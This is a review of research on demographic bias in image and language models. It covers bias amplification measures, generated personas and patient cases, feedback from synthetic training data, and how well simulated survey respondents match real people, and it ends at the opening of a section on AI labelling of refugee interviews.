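Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, learned from pictures in which 25 percent of the engineers were women, but only 10 percent of the engineers it drew were women. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found an explanation for this gap other than the model amplifying the bias.

People tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68 percent of captions on pictures of women stated the person's gender, compared with 30 percent on pictures of men. Among engineers, women appeared in 40 percent of the pictures whose captions stated a gender and in 10 percent of the rest. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", didn't state a gender, so the fair comparison is with training pictures whose captions didn't state one. The model matched its training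 data in that comparison.

The full study covered 62 jobs and four prompts. The researchers measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even split than the training pictures were:

amplification = |women's share in generated pictures − 50| − |women's share in training pictures − 50|

For engineers, this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points with all the captions and zero with the captions that don't state a gender. The averages across jobs and prompts were:

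| Training captions used for the comparison | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the job | 12.57 points |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Those most similar to the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 points |

The similarity between training captions and prompts matters because the two can use the same word for different people. Training captions that mention a "president" include the heads of companies and cricket boards, but the model usually drew a head of state.

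Seshadri and colleagues then used the training captions as prompts, and the amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of this drop is expected, because some captions state the gender and a model prompted for a female engineer will almost always draw one. For captions without gender words, the amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

Some amplification remains unexplained after both adjustments. It was 8.72 points with the prompt "A portrait photo of" and 1.11 points with "A photo of the face of". The researchers also left out jobs that were mostly one gender in the training pictures and mostly the other in the generated ones, and the averages don't show how much including them would have changed the result.

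The study suggests that the model learned its data fairly accurately and that people write prompts differently from captions. But someone who asks for pictures of engineers still gets only one woman in ten. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses American labour figures in which 16 percent of engineers are women. So the model under-represented women compared with the workforce, even though the training pictures as a whole over-represented them. Researchers who ask a language model for "a patient with diabetes" write the same kind of bare prompt.

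### The test for text

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for text. They used OLMo 7B, an early predecessor of Olmo 3, and its public training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 jobs, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the job. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 jobs. They then had the base model write about a million continuations of openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber".

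In almost every sector, women's share was lower in the model's writing than in the corpus. It was 3 points lower for office work, 7 for construction and 16 for farming, fishing and forestry. Cleaning was the exception, where women's share was 3 points higher. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the bias in its data.

However, their method could produce a difference of this size. In the corpus they counted gendered words, but in the model's output they counted whole texts and discarded any that mentioned both genders. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about lawyers, of which 60 mention only a man, 20 mention only a woman and 20 mention one of each. Women account for 40 of the 120 gendered words, or 33 percent. If a model reproduced these sentences perfectly, the researchers would discard the 20 mixed ones and count women in 20 of the remaining 80, or 25 percent. Women's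 share would fall by 8 points without any amplification. The researchers also didn't separate sentences that stress a person's gender from those that don't, a step that made a large difference for Stable Diffusion.

Even if the fall is real, it is a general shift towards men. Women's share also fell in personal care, where many jobs are mostly female. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, a mostly female job becomes less stereotyped when women's share of it falls.

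The two assistants built from this base model moved in the opposite direction. In engineering and architecture, women's share was 51 points higher in the finished assistant's writing than in the corpus, and in construction it was 10 points higher. On average, jobs were 25 points from an even split in the corpus, 35 in the base model's writing and 25 in the finished assistant's, but the finished assistant usually wrote about more women than men. It did so even though male words outnumbered female ones by 61 to 39 in the example answers used for fine-tuning. Gadhia and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Olmo 3, whose example answers seemed too balanced to explain how many women it wrote about.

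### Comparisons with the workforce

Companies keep most training data secret, so most audits compare a model's output with labour statistics. Most researchers who generate personas need to know whether the output is a reasonable picture of the workforce, and these comparisons show that, but they can't show whether the model exaggerates the bias in its training data.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in one of 106 jobs. They collected 75 stories per job from each model and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 jobs, and men made up at least 80 percent in 5.

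For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million personas for 41 jobs from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. In each prompt, they asked for a profile of someone who does the job in the United States, including age, gender, ethnicity and salary.

Image models have the opposite bias, toward men. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures for 20 jobs with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and software classified 76 percent of them as showing men. For ten jobs historically associated with women, the figure was still 58 percent. In one version's pictures, 22 percent of social workers were women, compared with 82 percent in the workforce. Newer versions were not consistently fairer. The third, SDXL, under-represented women most. However, the researchers generated pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, and SDXL's developers built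 it for larger ones, which may have affected its results.

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial image models and concluded that they amplify stereotypes. Men appeared in 93 percent of pictures of typically male jobs, compared with 81 percent in the workforce. But men were also over-represented in typically female jobs (22.5 percent of pictures, 17 percent of the workforce) and in neutral ones (68 percent and 50 percent). A general preference for men explains much of the over-representation. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software, and used language models to look up the labour figures, so the exact differences deserve some caution.

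| Audit | Output | Women's share compared with the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhan and colleagues | Stories from 10 language models | 14 to 29 points higher, depending on the model |
| Van der Linden and colleagues | Personas from 4 language models | 7 to 11 points higher in three models, 8 points lower in one |
| Gupta and Brown | Pictures from 4 versions of Stable Diffusion | 20 to 31 points lower, depending on the version |
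| Contreras | Pictures from 13 commercial models | 6 to 19 points lower, depending on the type of job |

The figures for personas are estimates for a typical job, not averages over all jobs. When van der Linden and colleagues pooled the four models, they estimated that women were under-represented by 6 points, but three of the four over-represented women when analysed separately. The figures for each model are therefore a better guide than the pooled one.

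Post-training probably explains part of the difference between stories and pictures. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before developers routinely tuned models on human feedback, made 82 percent of its main characters men in the same story test. But it is also much smaller and older than the other models, and any of these differences could have affected the result.

### More women in the same order

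A model can over-represent women in general and still exaggerate which jobs belong to which gender. Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two effects statistically. A simplified version of their approach uses the log-odds of a worker being a woman:

log-odds in the model = a + b × log-odds in the workforce

The number a shifts every job towards women if it is positive. The number b stretches the differences between jobs if it is above 1 and shrinks them if it is below 1. In this invented example, a multiplies the odds of a woman by four, and b is either 1 or 2:

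| Job | Women in the workforce | Shift only (b = 1) | Shift and stretch (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 5% | 17% | 1% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 73% | 64% |
| Nurse | 90% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Average | 45% | 62% | 55% |

Women are over-represented on average in both versions, and the jobs stay in the same order, but the last column has almost no female mechanics. A developer who checked only the average could bring it to exactly 50 percent and still leave every job more segregated than it is in reality.

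The personas looked much like the last column. Women were over-represented among engineers, software developers and nurses, while men were over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. The exaggeration often left no variety in gender. In the typical job, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99 percent of them the same gender. A researcher who asked one of these models for 200 primary school teachers could get 200 women.

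In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the gender that the model produced most often was the minority in the real workforce. In 20 of those, the model made a mostly male job mostly female. Only 23 percent of American chefs are women, for example, but all four models made most of their chefs women. This seriously misrepresents the workforce, but it reverses a stereotype.

The models distorted race even more. On average, they over-represented Hispanic workers by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, and under-represented White workers by 31 and Black workers by 9. Part of the White shortfall arises because American labour statistics count a White Hispanic worker in both groups, whereas the models almost always gave a persona one label. That difference can't explain why Gemini made 99.9 percent of its housekeepers Hispanic. Black workers were a small group to begin with, so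 the 9-point shortfall removed most of them and left almost none in many jobs.

Models can also understate real differences. In the jobs where the researchers could compare pay, American men typically earned about $7,600 a year more than women. Three of the four models usually gave men and women in the same job identical salaries. Personas from these models would be useless for studying the pay gap, although equal salaries are fairer by most standards.

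Human stereotypes are a third baseline. Chen, Zhan and colleagues ranked the 106 jobs by the share of characters who were men, then compared each model's ranking with one from labour statistics and one from people's ratings of how male each job seemed. All ten models' rankings were closer to the one from people's ratings. One version of Google's Gemma 2 put about 86 percent of job pairs in the same order as the ratings and about 81 percent in the same order as the labour statistics.

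That would make sense if the models learned about jobs from what people write, since writers draw on their beliefs as well as on statistics. But the difference is small, and the comparison slightly favours the ratings, because the labour statistics often put several of the rated jobs into one category, such as "Writers and Authors", and don't show which of them has more women. The ratings also date from 2003, so they may partly reflect the workforce of that time.

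### Women's age and experience

Age is a useful test because women and men in the American workforce differ little in age, so any consistent gap in a model's output is a distortion. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found such a gap in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, where women appeared younger than men. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, whose real ages are public, women were 6.5 years younger on average. In GPT-2, the more strongly a job or social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

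The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 jobs, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. Applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and gender itself, the age gap was 1.3 years.

They also had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores. Each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, which adds up to only 0.8 points over 20 years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

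Guilbeault and colleagues describe ChatGPT as amplifying the bias. That is true relative to the census, which shows no consistent gap. But ChatGPT's training text may contain a gap larger than 1.6 years, in which case ChatGPT reduced the bias it learned, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it does.

This is a problem for experiments on discrimination, in which researchers often send employers applications that differ only in the name. If they gave ChatGPT the names and had it write the applications, the women's would also show less experience, and an employer who preferred the men might be responding to that difference rather than to the name.

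### Invented patients

Teachers and researchers use short patient cases to train students and to test how doctors or software make decisions. In 2024, Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not write such cases without stereotyping patients, and that its cases did not reflect the demographic variety of people with each condition, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports in its review of the field that GPT-4 also recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups.

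Later studies found large errors in gender and race. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025) compared cases for 15 heart and circulatory conditions with real patients. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) tested the assistant version of OLMo 7B.

| Model | Condition | Group | Share of generated cases | Share of real patients |
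|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Heart failure | Men | 90% | About 50% |
| GPT-4 | High blood pressure | Men | 88% | About 49% |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Sarcoidosis | Black | 69% | About 38% |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Hepatitis B | Asian | 74% | About 21% |

Part of the error about race may come from confusing a group's risk with its share of patients. If a group makes up 13 percent of a population and its members are four times as likely as other people to get a disease, they are still only 37 percent of the patients. Medical texts often stress that a disease is more common in a certain group, but there is little reason to mention race when it makes no difference, just as captions mention a mechanic's gender mainly when she is a woman. A model trained on these texts could easily generate cases in which most patients belong to the group. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the generated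 cases with the medical text in a model's corpus, although OLMo's public training data would allow it.

The problem persists in newer models. GPT-4o over-represented men in 11 of the 15 heart and circulatory conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, by an average of 17 points. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the 15, by an average of 30 points. In 2026, *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that work through a problem before answering, on 36,000 cases of 18 conditions. In the median condition, o3-mini over-represented Black patients by 44 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31.

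Black people were therefore heavily over-represented as patients in this study and under-represented as workers in the persona study. The contrast could partly reflect the different models used in the two studies, but it is still a good reason to name the task when describing a model as biased "towards" or "against" a group.

The simplest remedy is to choose each patient's age, sex and race from real disease statistics and put them in the prompt. This corrects the proportions but doesn't stop the model from adding stereotyped details about the patient's job, habits or family, so someone still has to check the cases for them.

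### Whether generated data makes later models more biased

Some model output ends up in the training data of later models. Deas and colleagues found text in web corpora that imitated African American English and was probably machine-written. Developers also often have one model write example answers to train another. If each model slightly exaggerated the bias it learned and the next one learned from its output, the exaggeration could build up.

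Rare cases are the most vulnerable, partly because of chance. Suppose members of a small minority write one in every 1,000 documents, and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If a developer trains the next model on 1,000 documents generated by the first, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will reflect the minority. The next model then has no examples of the minority to learn from, and neither do its successors if they train only on each other's output. Real training sets are far larger, but they would also need to preserve far more rare groups, dialects and combinations of traits.

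Exaggeration makes the loss of minority views faster and more certain. In an invented example, 10 percent of human texts express a minority view, and each model generates text at a temperature of 0.8, which increases the log-odds of the majority view by a quarter. The outcome depends on whether developers replace the human texts with generated ones or add the generated ones to them. In the last column, each model trains on the human texts plus an equal amount of text from every earlier model.

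| Model | Minority view if generated text replaces human text | Minority view if generated text is added |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Second | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Third | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Fourth | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Fifth | 0.1% | 2.8% |

Keeping the human texts greatly slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because their share of the total shrinks each time. A developer could prevent this by giving the human texts extra weight. At a temperature of 1, the view would stay at about 10 percent in both columns, apart from random variation, so the prediction depends on models exaggerating.

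Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested how replacing real training images with generated ones affects bias. They took about 2.8 million captioned pictures from the web and used Stable Diffusion to generate a new picture from each caption. They replaced 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the real pictures with these, and trained a model on each resulting set to match pictures with text. In a second experiment, they did the same with a smaller collection and trained models to write captions.

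The results were mixed. As the share of generated pictures rose, the gap between men and women in how well the first model found the right picture shrank on one test, the gap between age groups grew, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half the results for this model showed no clear trend. One captioning model's skin-tone bias score rose from 1.1 to 3.1, but the other's ended where it began, at 2.2.

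Chen, Hirota and colleagues suggest two reasons bias didn't grow consistently. The real pictures were already very skewed, with about ten lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one in a labelled sample, so replacing them with biased generated ones may have changed little. Stable Diffusion also tends to blur faces in groups, which may have given the new models less information about gender and age. If so, better image generators would no longer limit bias in this way.

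The experiment is good evidence that generated data doesn't always increase bias, but a mild test of the feedback problem. The researchers replaced the pictures only once, whereas the worry is about many rounds. They also kept the original captions, which helped to preserve the rare cases. If a caption described an elderly woman repairing a car, the replacement picture was supposed to show one too. A language model that trains on freely generated text has no such captions to preserve rare cases. Chen, Hirota and colleagues cite a study by Taori and a colleague in which repeated training on generated data could worsen a dataset's biases.

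In the captioning experiment, keeping a modest amount of real data prevented most of the decline in the better model's score. On a standard measure of how closely captions match human ones, that score fell only from 105 to 102 as the researchers replaced the first 80 percent of the pictures, then to 85 when they replaced the last 20 percent.

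## How closely simulated respondents match real people

A survey that uses only simulated respondents has no real data to limit the effect of the model's bias. How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know, because a simulated sample can be accurate in one respect and badly wrong in another.

Current models often come close to the average answers on familiar opinion questions. They are much worse at reproducing how much people vary, how groups differ and which opinions go together. In most of the 2026 tests, a simple statistical method did at least as well as the best model.

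### Four separate tests

Researchers can compare a simulated sample with real people on averages, the spread of answers, differences between subgroups, and the relations between answers to different questions. In this invented example, 1,000 real people and 1,000 simulated ones rate their trust in the police and in their neighbours from 1 to 5. Half of each sample is under 40.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
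|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the police | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Average among people under 40 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Average among people 40 and over | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Correlation with trust in neighbours | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The simulated sample matches the real average exactly but gets the age gap, the spread of answers and the correlation wrong. A researcher comparing age groups would report a gap of 0.8 points when the true gap is 0.2. One looking for people who deeply distrust the police would find very few, because few simulated people choose 1. A researcher would also wrongly conclude from the correlation that people who trust the police nearly always trust their neighbours. Social scientists mostly study differences and relations like these, so a good match on averages is often the least useful of the four results.

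### From missing variety to "machine bias"

Argyle and colleagues had encouraging results with GPT-3, but the best-known warning came later, from Bisbee and colleagues in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). According to *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026), Bisbee's team found that simulated answers were close to real survey answers on average, but covered too narrow a range of positions and had the wrong links with demographic characteristics.

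*Machine Bias* (Boelaert and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers varied less between demographic groups than real people's answers did. The study put four questions from the World Values Survey to a range of models, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. It sorted the real respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and used a separate prompt for each group. For Mixtral, an open model, the typical difference between two groups on happiness was 29 percent of the difference among real respondents. The models didn't consistently favour any group, as the groups they represented best changed with the model and the topic.

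This result is hard to explain if errors simply mirror the training text. Developers train their models on much the same web pages, so if those pages favoured educated Americans, most models should do so too on most topics.

Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A model that gives nearly the same answer whoever it is imitating will seem to represent whichever groups hold that view. Boelaert and colleagues found that a group's distance from the model's average answer largely explained the error. But that average answer could come from the training text or from post-training, which differs between companies. Machine bias is therefore good evidence against a single tilt shared by all models, but weaker evidence that the training text has no influence.

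Two models can make different errors when simulating the same people. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) gave descriptions of about 8,000 invented Korean adults to Gemini 3.5 Flash and to K-EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG. They asked the models whether each person used each of eight digital services and compared the answers with a 2024 national survey of 8,693 people. Gemini greatly exaggerated the link between youth and technology use, underestimating the share of people in their 60s who stream video by 64 percentage points. K-EXAONE's errors depended more on the service than on age. Clichés in the training text could explain Gemini's pattern, but only if they were weaker in K-EXAONE's training text.

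### Averages and spread

Models match real people best on averages, though not everywhere. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested four models by giving them the demographics of real people from the American General Social Survey and from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. On the American questions, the models' overall results were very close to the real ones when they were asked for the probability of each answer, but the match was several times worse when they were asked for a single answer per person.

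In Korea, Gemini misestimated the share of people using each service by an average of 17 percentage points and K-EXAONE by 14, though both models ranked the services in roughly the right order. Kim and Cho suggest that American political opinions are easier to simulate because they are better documented and change more slowly than the use of new technology in Korea.

Simulated answers also vary too little, and this failure is more consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work in 2020. Each model received the age, job and other details of 100 of these employees. On questions about performance and engagement at work, the typical model's answers varied about half as much as the employees' answers. In the Korean study, Gemini's average scores on attitudes to technology varied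 71 percent as much as real people's, and K-EXAONE's varied 85 percent as much.

### Differences between groups

A model can make groups too similar or too different, and it can also put the differences between the wrong groups. Da Silva and colleagues measured these errors separately. They reran the test by Boelaert and colleagues with Mixtral and seven newer models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each result received three scores from 0 to 1:

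- Accuracy is how close each group's simulated answers are to its real ones.
- Adaptability is how close the typical difference between two groups is to its real size.
- Structure is how well the simulation reproduces which pairs of groups are similar and which are far apart.

The overall score combines them:

fidelity = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

Because the scores are multiplied, a high one can't make up for a very low one. Scores of 0.83, 0.60 and 0.06, for example, give a fidelity of 0.31.

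Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure score was 0.06. Giving every group the same answers, averaged over all the groups, would achieve a higher accuracy, between 0.85 and 0.92. The structure score means that the models' answers contained almost no information about which groups resemble each other. It may slightly understate the models' performance, because chance differences between small groups in the survey would lower even a perfect model's score.

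*When Synthetic Users Fail* found that the models' main problem was exaggerating differences between groups of people. Political views accounted for about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but for up to 67 percent in the models' answers. In the World Values Survey, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, while simulated people differed by 74. The study used only about 100 simulated respondents per question, and small samples produce larger differences by chance. This probably inflated some of the gaps, especially between countries, but it can't explain the result for banks, because seven political categories would account for only about 6 percent of the variation by chance.

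These findings seem to conflict, because da Silva and colleagues more often found groups that were too similar, in 43 of their 52 results for the newer models before any extra training. The prompts probably explain part of the difference. The American prompts stated each person's political views and party, which makes stereotyped answers more likely, while the prompts from *Machine Bias* described people by characteristics such as age, work and marital status. The measures also differ. If a model gives everyone in a group the same answer, group membership explains more of the variation even if the groups' averages are no further apart.

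Models can also get a group difference about right. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only whether a simulated employee was a manager, the answers moved by an average of 0.49 standard deviations. Real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. Changing only the employee's gender moved the answers by 0.06, and the real employees showed no significant gender difference.

No group had the largest errors in every case. Gemini's largest errors were overestimating teenage women's use of generative AI by 71 points and underestimating short-video use among men in their 40s by 65. K-EXAONE most overestimated generative AI use among teenage men and social media use among women of 70 and over. The errors for teenagers are partly an artefact, because every simulated teenager was 19 while the real ones were aged 10 to 19. In the test by da Silva and colleagues, fidelity differed far more between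 age groups and between employment groups than between men and women. None of the 2026 studies reports results for refugees, transgender people or disabled people, so they can't show how badly models simulate the groups that are hardest to survey.

### Relations between answers

Simulated people tend to be too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol with three American political surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulations as among real people. Simulated voters seldom disagreed with their party on an issue, though many real voters do. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were the most consistent, but this may be partly because it answered all of a simulated person's questions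 at once.

The same fault can create false findings. Among the real Lithuanian employees, those with better attitudes to change were more engaged at work, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. Nearly all the models reproduced this chain, but the indirect effect of attitudes on performance was 0.42 in the typical model and 0.16 in the real data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also checked seven other chains that had no detectable effect in the real data, and the typical model produced a significant effect for two of them. They then used each model's simulated employees to build a formula for predicting performance. For 20 of the 37 models, the formula predicted real employees' performance less accurately than guessing the average for everyone.

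Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found an even stronger effect in research on misinformation. They used three surveys, two American and one South Korean, in which a total of 1,571 participants had rated how strongly they believed false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they were to share them. The researchers then gave chat and reasoning models each participant's demographics, attitudes, media habits and social contacts, and asked the models the same questions.

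| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between believing and sharing | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Variation that the profile explains | 4% to 23% | 58% to 87% |

Real people sometimes share a claim they don't believe, perhaps because it is funny or shows which side they are on, but the simulated people almost never did. Information about social contacts helped predict real people's answers but made almost no difference to the simulated ones. These figures overstate what a single model would do, because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all the models first. Averaging removes random variation, so the averaged answers follow the profile more closely.

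Choi and colleagues then looked for the source of these errors in training text. They used OLMoTrace, a tool that finds relevant passages in the open training data of the Olmo models, and collected 187 passages that linked misinformation to a personal characteristic. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy appeared often, and the passages usually agreed on the direction of each link. The models' explanations of their answers also often included attitudes such as trust in science, but included social contacts much less often.

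So the models may be applying well-known research findings too rigidly. This is compatible with machine bias, since a model could learn from training text which characteristics matter without favouring the same groups on every topic. But the evidence is exploratory. The researchers searched for passages that stated such links, which doesn't show that the passages caused the errors. Social contacts may also have little effect because a model has to combine facts about several people to use them.

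### Whether simple methods do as well

Four of the studies compared models with methods that involve no language model.

| Study | Models | Simple method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Silva and colleagues | Mixtral and seven newer models | Give every group the same average answers | At least as accurate in 157 of 164 cases |
| *When Synthetic Users Fail* | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Look up the usual answer of people with the same demographics | Level with the best model in the US, and 11 to 22 points more accurate than the models across countries |
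| Kim and Cho | Gemini 3.5 Flash, K-EXAONE | Give every age and sex group the national average | Average error of 11.6 points, against 18.3 and 15.1 |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | 37 models from most major developers | Generate answers with a Gaussian copula | Score of 0.82, against 0.81 for the best model |

A Gaussian copula generates artificial answers with roughly the same frequencies and correlations as a real sample. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė built theirs from the answers of the 163 employees whom the models did not imitate. The similarity score combines five measures, and the real answers of the 100 imitated employees scored 0.89.

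These comparisons somewhat favor the simple methods, which all used real answers to the same questions. The best model received only personal details and still matched a copula built on 163 questionnaires, so it could have saved a researcher from collecting them. But the other 36 models did worse, and nobody could have identified the best one without the real answers. Newer versions weren't reliably better, and averaging all 37 models gave a lower score than any single model.

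### Attempts at repair

Training models on real survey answers slightly reduced their overall fidelity, on average, in a study by Da Silva and colleagues. They fine-tuned six open models on German or Mexican answers to the World Values Survey, then tested them on four questions that were not in the training data. Training on Mexican answers moved the models' answers closer to the Mexican average, but it also made the simulated groups of Mexicans more alike, with the median adaptability score falling from 0.62 to 0.42. Fidelity improved in only about two fifths of the subgroup comparisons.

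This type of fine-tuning teaches a model a country's typical answers, so it does little to preserve differences within the country. In a small check with one model, training on the full distribution of answers preserved more of these differences. The comparison was not controlled, so it is only weak evidence that better training targets would help.

Richer personas help in some ways. In the Korean study, adding a description of each person's background and hobbies cut the average error for age and sex groups from 22 points to 18 for Gemini and to 15 for K-EXAONE. Both errors were still larger than the error from using the national average for everyone.

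Background stories can also make answers look more realistic just by making them more random. Bang and colleagues checked this by having each simulated person answer twice. Among real people surveyed ten days apart, 8 percent of answers switched sides. Among Qwen3.8 personas given life stories or told to hold mixed views, 15 to 18 percent did. When the researchers forced these personas to answer as consistently as people do, the excessive correlations between issues returned.

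The researchers' own method gives each simulated person lasting differences from other people. It randomly assigns a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some issues on which the person departs from the party line. People with little interest in politics depart from it more often. The researchers then adjust the answers to match real survey totals for each party. At similar levels of consistency, this method brought Qwen's correlations closer to the real ones than any other, with an error of 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the next best method and 1.10 between two samples of real people.

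The method's departures are random, so they make the sample look more like a real one but don't show which people hold unusual views. Researchers must also name every issue in the prompt, because the departures do not carry over to unnamed ones. A simple instruction to hold mixed views worked better than this method with GPT-6.1-Sol after the adjustment to party totals.

Prompting a model to consider several viewpoints has a similar weakness. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 write five opinions for each of a person's characteristics before answering. The answers became more varied, and their overall distribution was the closest to the real one in five of nine comparisons. But predictions for individuals remained only slightly better than chance. For half the questions, the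 opinions were all on the same side whoever the person was, such as always supporting video surveillance in public places.

Combining real and simulated answers works better, but mainly when there are very few real answers. Kim and Cho used part of the Korean survey to estimate how each model's errors changed with age, subtracted those errors, and tested the result on the rest of the survey. They also tried several methods that used only the real answers. The table shows the average error in percentage points for age and sex groups.

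| Real respondents used | Corrected Gemini | Corrected K-EXAONE | Best method with real answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| About 250 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| About 860 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 2,598 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

With 80 real respondents, the simulation reduces the error by one or two points. That may be worthwhile, since 8,000 simulated people cost only about $25 with Gemini. With 860 real respondents, the researcher is better off without the simulation. Correction could be more useful for a group with no real respondents. When Kim and Cho left out one group at a time, both corrected models beat a regression on the real answers from the other groups, but only K-EXAONE did when the mismatched teenage groups were excluded.

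### When a study asks a new question

Simulation is most tempting for questions that no survey has asked. A researcher can first test the model on questions with known answers, but passing that test doesn't establish that the model's answers to new questions will match those of real people.

Suppose a model passes ten questions chosen at random from a large set. A model that fails on 26 percent of the set would still pass all ten about 5 percent of the time, so a researcher can't confidently rule out a failure rate of one in four, even on new questions just like those in the set. New questions are often different, and the known ones may be easier because the training text can include their published results.

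Small changes in wording can greatly change simulated answers. The Korean survey described short videos with a term that usually means subscription streaming services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho replaced the term with the names YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of Gemini's simulated people who said they watched short videos rose from 32 to 77 percent. Real people might also have answered differently, but nobody gave them both versions. In a separate test, putting the questions in random order raised Gemini's figure from 33 to 60 percent. A model that matches real people on one version of a question may therefore not match them on another.

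Researchers also have to test a model on the kind of result they want to claim. If a model gets averages right on similar recent questions in the same population, a researcher has some reason to trust its average on a new question. But models often get averages right while getting group differences and the relationships between opinions wrong, so accurate averages are weak evidence for those other results. To support a claim about group differences, the researcher would need to test the model on group differences, preferably with several questions that weren't used to choose the model or prompt. For an important finding, it is safer to ask a few hundred real people the new question.

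A successful test can go out of date. When Kim and Cho applied their 2024 corrections to simulated answers for 2025, the average error was 12 points for Gemini and 13 for K-EXAONE. Reusing the real answers from 2024 gave an error of less than 7 points. Over that year, the share of Koreans who had used generative AI rose from 14 to 32 percent. The models' original estimates for 2024 were around 40 percent, which was far too high for that year but fairly close for 2025. A researcher with only the simulation could not have known which year the estimates fitted.

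## Whether errors in AI labelling change research findings

When researchers use a model to label interviews, the words come from real people, but the findings depend on the model's labels. Researchers have repeated analyses from more than twenty published studies with models' labels in place of human ones, and the conclusions often changed, even with models released in 2026. It is much harder to show how many of these changes come from bias in the training data.

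### Interviews with Rohingya refugees

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) uses 2,407 open-ended interviews from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, where Rohingya refugees live in camps. Interviewers asked refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. The journal version appeared in *Sociological Methods & Research* in 2025.

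Sociologists read a subset of the interviews closely, developed 25 codes, and applied them to 789 interviews, one question and answer at a time. They distinguished ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a doctor, from aspirations, which concern values such as living with dignity. Aspirations could be religious or secular. Other codes recorded whether parents had the money, knowledge and ability to help their child, or relied on God. An answer could receive several codes.

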